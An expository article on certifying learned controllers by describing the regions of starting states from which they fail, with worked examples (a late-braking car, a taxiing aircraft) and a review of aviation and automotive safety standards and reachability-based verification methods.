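# Certifying learned controllers by describing where they fail

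## Controllers, failure regions and decision trees: the basic terms

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions from sensor readings or the state of a system, and that is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Learned controllers steer vehicles, fly drones and move robot arms, and many of them are neural networks. Some are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the controller until its actions earn a high numerical reward. Others are trained to imitate an expert's recorded decisions. Neither method by itself guarantees anything about how the finished controller will behave.

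Such a controller works from some starting states and fails from others. If engineers could describe the failing states with a short rule, such as "faster than 15 m/s and less than 60 m from an obstacle", an operator could keep the system out of them, and an assessor could see which conditions are dangerous. It is harder to judge whether such a rule can support a safety certificate (a documented judgment that the system is safe enough for a stated use), because that depends on how many of the failures the rule covers and whether anyone has proved that coverage or only tested it.

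### The controller in its loop

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) studies a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, from which a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A fixed formula converts the two estimates into a turning rate. The turn changes the next picture, from which the network makes new estimates. The controller and aircraft form a *closed loop* because each affects the other over time.

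A controller in a closed loop can correct many of its errors. If the network misjudges one picture and the aircraft turns slightly the wrong way, the next picture shows the aircraft off the line and the controller can steer back. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a vision error may not matter at all to a robot that is standing still but may wreck a fast drone. The network's error rate per picture is therefore a poor guide to how often the aircraft leaves the runway.

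Conversely, a system can fail even though every action looks acceptable. One cause is that small errors accumulate. A controller that imitates an expert drifts slightly off the expert's path, into states that its training data hardly cover, and its errors there carry it further off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which any disturbance dies away exponentially fast and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. They proved that any equally smooth and predictable imitator makes errors in operation that are larger than its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. In their simulation of one such system, random noise and no control at all both did worse than the learned controllers at first, but better than all of them in the end. This worst-case result applies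 to imitators that learn from recordings alone, and it no longer holds if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's path.

The other cause does not require errors to accumulate. A car accelerating towards an obstacle can reach a speed at which it can no longer brake in time, even though it has not hit anything yet. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, conclude that blocking actions whose next state is unsafe is not enough, because the action that caused the crash may come many steps before it.

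### Failed states and the starts that lead to them

A *failure* occurs when the system enters a set of states that someone has declared unacceptable. For the taxiing aircraft, these are the positions 10 m or more from the centreline. For automatic emergency braking, the teaching example in *Principles of Safe Autonomy* (Mitra, 2026), they are the states in which the gap to the vehicle ahead is zero or less. Engineers can define this set without knowing anything about the controller.

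The *failure region* is a different set. It contains the starting states and conditions from which the closed loop ends in failure. Write x(t) for the state that the loop reaches at time t after starting in x, O for the set of failed states, and T for the length of time considered. Then

F = { x : x(t) lies in O for some t between 0 and T }.

In most of these states, no failure has happened yet. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car driving through a forest. The failed states are where the trees are. The states from which the driver can no longer avoid a tree form a larger set, which depends on how the car moves. Worse brakes enlarge this set without changing the failed states.

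Control engineers call a set of this larger kind a *backward reachable tube*, or backward reachable set, but they use the name in two ways. Qadri and colleagues, and *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), use it for the starts from which failure follows whatever the controller does, when disturbances such as wind are at their worst. Robotics has a term for nearly the same idea, *inevitable collision state*, which was introduced in the paper *Inevitable collision states*. Chakraborty and colleagues, and Akinwande, Katz and colleagues in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), instead use the name for the starts from which failure follows under the particular controller at hand, which is the meaning that matches F. If nothing disturbs the system, F includes every start from which failure is unavoidable, plus those from which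 a better controller would have prevented it.

Disturbances complicate the definition because the same start may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish starts that *may* reach a given set of states from those that *must*. A safety claim concerns the starts that may reach a failed state.

The taxiing aircraft shows both sorts of failure. If it starts too close to the edge of the runway, it cannot turn sharply enough to stay on, whatever the time of day or cloud cover. From other starting states, it fails only in certain light. From one of these, the aircraft ran off the runway in the morning because the network misidentified a side marking as the centreline, but it taxied successfully at night, when the marking was too dark to cause that error. From another, it taxied successfully in the morning but failed at night because the network could no longer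 detect the centreline. A rule based only on position and heading would get at least one of these cases wrong, so a failure region has to include conditions as well as states.

### An invented example: the late-braking car

This invented example is simple enough to solve by hand. A car travels at a speed v between 0 and 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle at a distance d between 0 and 150 m. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. The right action in every state is to brake at once. The learned controller does so at speeds up to 15 m/s, but brakes one second late at higher speeds.

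Braking from speed v takes v/5 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. A delay of one second at speed v adds v metres. The car therefore hits the obstacle in two cases:

- d is below v²/10, at any speed;
- v is above 15 m/s and d is below v + v²/10.

| Speed | Any controller crashes if d is below | This controller crashes if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
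| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 120 m |

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from an obstacle. A controller that brakes immediately stops the car with 10 m to spare. The learned controller lets the car travel 20 m before braking, which leaves only 30 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the car starts 100 m away at the same speed, the learned controller brakes just as late, but the car stops 40 m short of the obstacle.

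The condition d < v²/10 does not depend on learning. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) derives a curve of the same form for a point mass that can brake at one unit of deceleration. The mass needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so the region of inevitable collision widens with the square of the speed. His extreme example is a vehicle 2 m from a wall at 100 km/h.

The controller fails from 27.5% of the space of speeds and distances, and the controller's delay accounts for only 7.5 percentage points of that. The whole space is a rectangle of area 30 × 150 = 4,500. The area under the curve v²/10, from 0 to 30 m/s, is 30³/30 = 900, or 20% of the rectangle. The strip that the delay adds, from 15 to 30 m/s, has area (30² − 15²)/2 = 337.5, or 7.5%.

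What a description should cover depends on its use. Someone who wants to know where the car must not be needs the whole 27.5%, while someone retraining the controller needs only the 7.5% that comes from the controller's own errors, since training cannot improve the brakes. A rule that only repeated the stopping-distance formula would cover 73% of the failing area but none of the controller's errors.

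These percentages also don't measure how often the car will crash. A region's share of the area equals how often the car starts there only if every combination of speed and distance is equally likely. Some calculations assume this. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026), for example, defines the probability of failure by a uniform measure over the inputs and gets 0.30026 for one of its examples. On a road the assumption is false. Hardly anyone is 20 m from a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s. Coming round a bend at 16 m/s to find a queue 40 m ahead is much more common, and that start lies in the 7.5% strip, so the strip could easily account for most of the crashes despite its small area.

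### Describing the region, and scoring the description

A *failure description* is a readable rule, tree or formula meant to describe the failure region F. The *described region* D is the set of states it picks out, whether or not they fail. D seldom matches F exactly. It is an *over-approximation* if it contains all of F and possibly some safe states, and an *under-approximation* if it contains only failures but possibly not all of them. Many described regions are neither, because they miss some failures and include some safe states.

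Mitra's lecture proves that an emergency brake works by using a crude upper bound on stopping distance, which also gives an over-approximation for the invented car. Braking from speed v at a rate a takes at most v/a, and the car never goes faster than v, so it covers at most v²/a. With a = 5 that gives v²/5, twice the true distance. The rule "d is below v²/5" therefore contains every unavoidable failure. It also contains the late-braking failures, because v²/5 is larger than v + v²/10 at any speed above 10 m/s. However, it includes many safe starts as well.

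Every starting state outside an over-approximation is safe, but a state inside it may be safe or may fail. Kresse and colleagues note that, similarly, a controller that a verification method cannot certify may still be safe. An under-approximation contains only starting states that are certain to fail, though states outside it may fail too. Akinwande and colleagues compute both kinds of set, which they call outer and inner sets. They use the outer sets to show that a system avoids its unsafe states, and the inner ones to show that it reaches its goal.

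Two scores measure how far D is from F when it is neither kind, or when nobody knows. *Recall* is the share of all failures that lie inside the described region. *Precision* is the share of the described region that really fails. As formulas, with |·| for the size of a set:

recall = |F ∩ D| / |F|, precision = |F ∩ D| / |D|.

In practice "size" usually means a count of test cases. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example using rules that predict whether an image has a certain visual feature. Of 7,203 images, 4,000 have it. One rule picks out 2,900 of these and 31 images without the feature, so its precision is 98.94% and its recall is 72.5%. Another picks out the remaining 1,100 and 221 images without the feature, so its precision is 83.27% and its recall is 27.5%. The rules come from different branches of one tree, and when they are joined by "or" they find all 4,000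 with a precision of about 94%, so one should score the whole description before judging it by a single rule.

A rule that over-approximates the failure region has a recall of 100%, and one that under-approximates it has a precision of 100%. The converse holds when the scores are computed on the true sets, but not when they are computed on a sample. A rule that covers every failure in a thousand tests has a recall of 100% on those tests, but the failure region may extend well beyond them. *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) uses learned trees to explain why a physical system violated its requirements. It interprets low precision as false leads for the engineer to inspect and low recall as contributing conditions that the diagnosis missed, and it states that neither score guarantees soundness. The lowest recall it reports is 69.3%.

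### How to read a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about a state, asked in a fixed order. The reader starts at the top question, the *root*, and follows the branch for each answer until reaching a *leaf*, which holds the result.

*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) gives a small real example of a decision tree. A building has ten rooms, two of them with heaters, and its verified heating controller fills a table of 52,488 rows. The dtControl software reduced this table to a tree with three questions. Suppose the rooms are at 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 degrees and so on up to 21.0. The root compares the second room's temperature with a threshold of 20.625 degrees. That room is at 20.2, so the reader goes left, and one more question leads to a leaf that turns on both heaters. The tree also shows that only two of the ten rooms need a thermometer, which would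 be hard to see in the table.

The failures of the late-braking car can also be described by a decision tree with three questions. The first question, at the root, is whether d is below v²/10. If it is, the car crashes. If not, the second question is whether v is above 15. If it is not, the car stops in time. If it is, the third question is whether d is below v + v²/10. The car crashes if it is and stops in time if it is not. Each path from the root to a leaf gives one rule, which joins the answers along the path with "and".

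| Answers on the path | Rule | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| yes | d < v²/10 | crash |
| no, no | d ≥ v²/10 and v ≤ 15 | safe |
| no, yes, yes | d ≥ v²/10 and v > 15 and d < v + v²/10 | crash |
| no, yes, no | d ≥ v²/10 and v > 15 and d ≥ v + v²/10 | safe |

The start at 20 m/s and 50 m follows the tree's no, yes and yes branches in turn. This tree is exact, and its two crash leaves also separate unavoidable failures from those the controller causes.

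This tree is exact because its questions contain the right formula. Ordinary tree-learning programs use only questions about whether one variable is above or below some number, so every leaf is a rectangle in the plane of v and d, and a finite number of rectangles can follow a curve only in steps. Ashok and colleagues also allow questions about weighted sums of the variables, which give slanted but still straight edges. To get the curve, somebody has to supply v² as a ready-made quantity, and for most systems that matter, nobody knows beforehand which quantity is needed.

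Rules from a learned tree also need some caution because a leaf can mix safe and failing runs. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) simulate many runs, give each a number that is negative if the run broke its safety requirement, and fit a tree to the numbers. From a leaf with a negative value, they trace the path back to the root and collect the conditions, reversing each one to which the answer was no. In one of their examples this yields "phi at most 4.18 and phi at most 7.525", where the second condition is redundant. The value at a leaf is an average over the runs that ended up there, so some runs in a leaf marked as failing can be safe, and some in a leaf marked as safe can be failures. If no leaf is negative, the program makes a rule from the leaf with the value closest to zero. Kundu and colleagues use the rule to decide where to look,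 and simulate new runs from inside the region to see which of them fail.

### Three things a tree may represent

The heating tree and the braking tree look alike but represent different things. A tree can represent the controller itself, the actions it may take, or its errors. The invented car has a tree of each kind.

| The tree represents | A leaf holds | For the late-braking car |
|---|---|---|
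| the controller | one action | v above 15: brake after one second; otherwise brake now |
| the allowed actions | a set of actions | d at least v + v²/10: brake now or a second later; d from v²/10 up to that: brake now; d below v²/10: no safe action |
| the errors | crash or safe | the tree with four leaves above |

The controller's own tree contains a single question, which is not about distance. Someone can read the whole tree and still not know where the car crashes, because that depends on the brakes, which the tree does not describe. Reading a tree can still expose a mistake. Ashok and colleagues noticed from the tree of a cruise controller that the car slowed down when the vehicle ahead was far away, and traced this to a bug in the model. But a readable tree does not certify the controller. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) copies a learned controller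 for a power grid into a compact tree, and still calls for action filters and a fallback before deployment.

A tree of allowed actions can filter another controller's actions, and engineers call such a filter a *shield*. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, calculate one for a player who must keep a ball bouncing and decides every tenth of a second whether to hit it. They divide the ball's heights and speeds into small cells, use simulated samples to work out which choices in each cell keep the ball in play, and compress the result into a tree that allows exactly the same actions. Because the method relies on samples, the shield may overlook a rare case.

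Only a tree of errors is a failure description. It gives no instructions. For the car at 20 m/s and 50 m, its leaf is labelled "crash", while the tree of allowed actions has "brake now".

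## How safety certification uses lists of hazardous conditions

Safety assessors routinely approve systems that sometimes fail. They list the hazard conditions, the circumstances that can lead to harm, and rate how bad the harm could be. They set a maximum tolerable frequency for each condition and look for evidence that the system stays below it. A failure description could supply entries for such a list, but aviation and the car industry have different requirements for entries.

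### Aircraft

Large aeroplanes in Europe must meet CS-25, a set of specifications from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a matching rule, which it explains in the advisory circular AC 25.1309. Under both, the manufacturer works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or acted at the wrong moment. The results are *failure conditions*, the effects on the aircraft and its occupants that one or more failures cause or contribute to. Losing all wheel braking on landing is an example. The severity of the effect determines how rare the condition must be.

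| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development level for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

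For hardware, the manufacturer calculates whether each condition meets its target. If two independent brake channels each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is rare enough even for a catastrophic condition. The calculation is invalid if one event can disable both channels, so the rules also forbid any single failure that would cause a catastrophe.

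Calculating failure probabilities from wear does not work for software, which does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Aviation standards therefore assign no probability to such errors. They require more rigorous development the worse an error's possible effect, from level D up to level A. A learned controller is software, so it falls under the same scheme.

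### Cars, with and without a fault

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is the probability of being in a situation where the fault matters. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

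Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. If neither severity nor controllability is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, and needs no special safety process. Brakes that lock by themselves at motorway speed might rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and so give level D. For random hardware faults, level D also sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours. For software, the level determines how rigorous development must be, as in aviation.

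A fault analysis would find no faults in the late-braking car, because its sensors, brakes and computer all work and its controller does what training made it do. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of harm, which occurs when nothing has broken.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, follow the standard's example of automatic emergency braking from hazard to test. The hazardous behaviour is braking for an obstacle that is not there. A car behind might crash into the braking car, so the behaviour is neither harmless nor controllable in general, and engineers have to address it. They do not consider exposure in this decision, so they cannot drop a hazard just because it is rare.

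Next the engineers need an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk they may leave in place. In the example, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The engineers divide the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the year's number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 300,000 collisions, that allows one false stop per 2 million km, and a safety factor makes the limit stricter. The comparison is cautious in that many false stops cause no collision, but it also assumes that the system prevents every rear-end collision, which no emergency brake does. Finally, the engineers turn the criterion into a *validation target*, for example a distance to drive and a maximum number of false stops.

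A function can appear safe under ISO 26262 and still need a risk assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads with clear lane markings. In the fault analysis, they rated its unintended activation QM (quality management) because the driver remains responsible for the car. But the perception software can misclassify an unsuitable road as suitable. That error has a severity of S2 and a controllability of C2, so ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

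### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | area 1 | area 2 |
| Unknown | area 4 | area 3 |

Engineers move a scenario from area 3 to area 2 by discovering it, and from area 2 to area 1 by improving the system or restricting its use. Suppose they have tested the late-braking car only at 10 m/s. All the crashes caused by its delay are then in area 3. One test at 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle moves that one starting condition to area 2. If the engineers then work out the rule "v above 15 and d below v + v²/10", they move every starting condition that fits the rule at once. A correct failure description can identify in one step hazardous scenarios that would otherwise take many tests to find. If the description is wrong, engineers will count scenarios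 as known without knowing what the car does in them.

Engineers look for *triggering conditions* in area 3. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) describes a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The standard's full definition also includes conditions that leave a system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse.

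A triggering condition is part of the scenario, and the weakness it exposes in the system is called a *functional insufficiency*. The condition only has to contribute to the hazardous behaviour, so it need not lead to harm every time. For the invented car, the insufficiency is the one-second delay. The triggering condition is an obstacle that appears when the car is travelling at more than 15 m/s, at a distance where the car could stop in time if not for the delay. The unavoidable crashes, where d is below v²/10, need a different remedy, such as a lower speed or a longer-range sensor, so a list of triggering conditions for the controller should keep them separate.

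### Why learned controllers strain the method

Engineers can often derive a sensor's triggering conditions from physics. For example, fog hides objects from a camera, and metal structures send strong echoes back to a radar. Engineers have much less to reason from with a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who write from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that aviation software normally begins with written "shall" statements, to which engineers can trace the code. A network gets its behaviour from training data, and nobody can trace its individual weights to a requirement.

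Code coverage, a standard check on software testing, does not work for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software check that their tests run every part of the code, since a part that never ran may hide an error. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, so the figure no longer distinguishes thorough testing from poor testing.

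*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. Its engineers cannot specify in advance what output a given input should produce. They can require a certain accuracy on a test set, but this does not identify which inputs lead to bad estimates.

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to work. Manufacturers usually define it by things such as road type, weather and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that these boundaries do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to a learned component, so the operating domain may not separate the conditions an assessor needs to tell apart. For example, a domain that lists "morning" and "night" does not mention side markings, such as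 the one that misled the taxiing aircraft in the morning.

### The opening in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers the case where a system meets its safety requirements on only part of its input space. According to Patel and Jung, the system's developers must identify this limitation and report it to the developers of the surrounding system. The latter can then compensate for it, for example by limiting the vehicle's speed or adding a second sensor.

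A failure description fits this requirement well because it identifies the part of the input space where the system fails. The specification includes such a description in the safety process but does not set a standard for its quality. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note that ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives but leaves open how developers verify and quantify them. On that reading, either a tree with measured recall or a remark that detection gets worse in rain could serve as the report. Patel and Jung add that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for another condition only after a test in that other condition.

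The helicopter project uses a small example of such a description. Its model reads 14 flight parameters over 25 time steps. The engineers can narrow the operating domain to exclude regions where they have too little data or the model performs badly, and the software marks the estimate as invalid whenever the input lies outside the domain. For example, a rule can be that the first parameter is below one limit and the tenth is above another. The rest of the helicopter needs only the "valid" or "invalid" mark, not the reason the model performs badly there.

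### From generated scenarios to a hazard table

In October 2026, Hodge and colleagues tried to produce entries for such a list automatically. They tested a simulated robot that drives around a circular room and visits numbered tiles along the wall in ascending order while avoiding obstacles. It senses its surroundings with seven laser beams, none of which points backwards. They had trained its controller by reinforcement learning on 15 million random rooms. Training started with two tiles and worked up to twenty, among five fixed and five movable obstacles of size 1.0. The test rooms were harder, with up to ten movable obstacles of sizes up to 3.0.

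One language model wrote the test rooms, another criticised them, and the first revised them before the simulator ran each room 50 times. The program counted a room as difficult if the robot finished at most 45 of the 50 runs, had more than 24 collisions, or visited fewer than three quarters of the tiles on average. If a room was difficult, the program requested similar ones; otherwise it requested something new. For comparison, Hodge and colleagues made two sets of random rooms, one with 1 to 10 movable obstacles and one with 5 to 10. Each of the three methods supplied 512 rooms, or 25,600 runs.

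The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in the two random sets. In the generated rooms, it completed fewer runs and collided more often. It is hard to tell how much of this came from clever layouts, because the language model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while neither random set held those numbers at the maximum. The generated rooms also covered the space of possible layouts less evenly than the random ones.

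A completed run can include collisions, even though the study's safety requirement is zero collisions. A run ends when the robot reaches the last tile, goes to a wrong tile or runs out of time, but not when it collides with something. Hodge and colleagues give detailed figures for four generated rooms, from which the number of completed runs can be calculated by subtraction.

| Room, 50 runs each | Collisions | Out of time | Wrong tile | Completed |
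|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start | 144 | 2 | 5 | 43 |
| The same idea, with the start partly cleared | 89 | 15 | 7 | 28 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | 6 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| Obstacles across the direct routes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The robot completed 43 runs in the first of these rooms while averaging almost three collisions per run.

Hodge and colleagues then grouped difficult rooms by themes in the language model's descriptions and drew up a hazard table with two rows. One row covers layouts with "dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point". It lists a complex spatial arrangement as the triggering condition and oscillating plans as the reason the robot gets stuck. The other row covers tiles that the robot cannot reach because the gap is narrower than the robot. It lists the lack of a rear-facing sensor as the cause of collisions when the robot then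 has to reverse.

The table is too loose to check as a failure description. It gives no number for "dense" or "near", so two engineers could disagree about whether a new room belongs to the first row. Density near the start may well matter, but the detailed figures show that it cannot be the whole condition. When the language model cleared some obstacles from the starting area, collisions fell, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15. The room with fewer obstacles near the centre, where the robot starts, still had 14 failed runs out of 50.

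The table also gives no precision or recall. About a fifth of the runs in random rooms failed, and counting how many of those failures were in rooms with a dense cluster near the start would have given a first estimate of recall. An assessor would also need to know how often such layouts occur where the robot will work, how severe the collisions are and what frequency is tolerable, none of which is in the table. The table's explanations are tentative because Hodge and colleagues kept no logs of the robot's actions. The row about narrow gaps includes rooms that no controller could complete without touching something, so more training will not fix those failures.

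The study's definition of a triggering condition has another problem. Its formula gives a room the value 1 if the robot breaks a safety constraint during the run, and 0, labelled "known safe", if it does not. This is the definition of the failure region, and it applies to a whole scenario rather than to a condition within it. The controller also chooses its actions partly at random, so the same room can get a 1 on one run and a 0 on the next, and 50 runs without a failure do not establish that it is safe.

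The study shows that a program on a laptop can find difficult rooms and turn some of them into reproducible test cases. Those individual rooms have moved from area 3 to area 2. The two rows generalise from these rooms, and nobody has tested whether the generalisation holds.

### What aviation accepts so far

Aviation had no finished standard for learned controllers at the start of December 2026. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025, with general requirements for trustworthiness. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's concept paper, which offers guidance ahead of the rules, has advanced further in the subjects it covers. The draft of its third issue, which EASA (2026)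 released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are jointly writing the industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), restricts the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and no longer change in operation. The first issue also excludes development levels above C, the more rigorous levels demanded for hazardous or catastrophic effects. The target for publication was then June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also schedules a June 2027 report on what is missing for reinforcement learning. Even once published, the standard would not cover a controller trained like the robot's.

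The FAA proceeds case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A level D function was deliberately chosen because the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm.

The European material on known limitations contains more questions than thresholds. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants where the operating domain ends and what the system should not be used for. It also suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. A failure description could help answer all of these questions.

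The ARP6983 presentation is stricter in tone, treating a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But it allows qualification with Open Problem Reports, which record known problems that remain in an approved product. An applicant could use such a report to record a described failure region if they can show what the failures would do to the aircraft. Neither document gives a minimum recall for such a description.

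### When a list is complete enough

The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour depends on an assumption about how many catastrophic failure conditions an aircraft has. The European guidance on CS-25 starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from aircraft systems, which leaves 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. The guidance then assumes, arbitrarily by its own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gives each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. A few extra conditions at that rate would hardly matter, but one unlisted condition that causes a catastrophe once in a million hours would add ten times the allowance for all the listed ones combined.

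Aircraft engineers still have reason to trust their lists, because an aircraft has a limited number of functions to lose and its parts break in ways that engineers have studied for decades. The list of effects is also short for a learned controller, because a taxiing aircraft either stays on the runway or leaves it. The list of inputs that produce the effect is harder to write. A network has no parts with familiar ways of breaking that engineers could use to derive that list, so a failure description has to supply it.

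*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every possible driving situation. The car industry usually responds with the classification tree method, in which engineers divide the inputs into branches and choose tests that cover them. The tree organises the situations the engineers thought of, but it does not show where the controller fails. The paper argues that complex operating domains need more general structures than trees.

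ISO 21448 requires the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, as well as from known ones, to meet the acceptance criterion, which means estimating failures that nobody has listed. The list of scenarios can be incomplete as long as the listed and unlisted risks together stay within the criterion. Suppose the emergency brake may stop falsely at most once per 2 million km. If the listed conditions account for one false stop per 4 million km, everything missing from the list may add at most one more per 4 million km.

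## Failure regions established by calculation and proof

If a proof shows that the list contains every failure, there are no unlisted failures to estimate. For the late-braking car, such a proof took a few lines of algebra, because the example gave both the strength of the brakes and the controller's delay. A computer can do the same for larger systems if the *dynamics* and the controller, including all its weights or thresholds, are in a form that a solver can handle. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. This method can't be applied directly to the taxiing aircraft, because its controller works from camera pictures and no simple formula gives the picture from the aircraft's position, the light and the clouds.

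Solvers handle *piecewise affine* functions well. Such a function divides the state space into flat-sided pieces, called polytopes, and computes a weighted sum plus a constant in each. The car's braking has this form because in one second the speed falls by 5 and the distance by v − 2.5. Many neural networks have it too, because they consist of *ReLU* neurons, which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 2x − 1) gives 0 when x is below 0.5 and 2x − 1 when x is above it. As long as the same neurons stay active, the whole network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant. The difficulty is the number of pieces. A decision tree has one per leaf, but a network of n neurons may have up to 2ⁿ, which is 256 for eight neurons and a 91-digit number for 300.

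### Growing regions from simulated runs

Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, avoid listing all the pieces in advance. The engineer supplies a set of permitted states and a goal region inside it. A start is safe if the closed loop reaches the goal from there, and unsafe if it leaves the permitted states first. The program then repeats four steps:

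1. It picks a random state that it has not yet classified.
2. It simulates the closed loop from that state until the run reaches the goal, leaves the permitted states or enters a region that the program has already classified. If none of this happens within a set time, the program drops the run.
3. It notes which formula applied at each step of the run. Then it solves a linear program to find a region around the run where the same formulas apply in the same order and every run ends in the same place.
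4. It adds the regions along the run to the safe or the unsafe set, and links each one to the region that follows it.

The links form trees, with the goal at the root of the safe ones and the forbidden states at the root of the unsafe ones.

The late-braking car shows how much step 3 can establish from a single simulated run. Suppose the program picks a start at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, and simulates in one-second steps. The car coasts for a second and is then 30 m away. After one second of braking it is 12.5 m away at 15 m/s, and after another it reaches the obstacle at 10 m/s. For any start with speed v above 15 m/s and distance d that goes through the same sequence, the distance left after three seconds is d − 3v + 10. The car therefore crashes in the third second from every start with v above 15 and d between 2v − 2.5 and 3v − 10. These starts form a four-sided region that makes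 up 18% of the car's failure region. With its usual settings, the program would find only a parallelogram inside this four-sided region.

The program labels each state safe, unsafe or not yet classified. Engineers can stop it at any time, and the safe and unsafe labels are still correct. The unsafe states under-approximate the failure region, and the unsafe and unclassified states together over-approximate it. The gap between the two approximations shrinks as the program runs.

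Sadraddini and colleagues also prove that their method is *probabilistically complete*. If a state lies strictly inside the true safe or unsafe region, the probability that the program classifies it approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes that sampling has some chance of hitting every part of the state space with nonzero volume, and that step 3 has some chance of producing a region larger than a fixed minimum size. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how much of the space will remain unclassified after a thousand runs. The minimum region size can also be tiny for a network with many small pieces.

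### A pendulum next to a wall

The test case is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright, with a springy wall on one side. The state consists of the angle and angular velocity, and the dynamics have one piece for free motion and another for contact with the wall. The controller may use the wall to bounce the pendulum back. For one neural network, plots after 34 and 137 rounds show the safe region growing outwards from the goal and the unsafe region growing inwards from the edges, mostly in slivers that follow the simulated runs.

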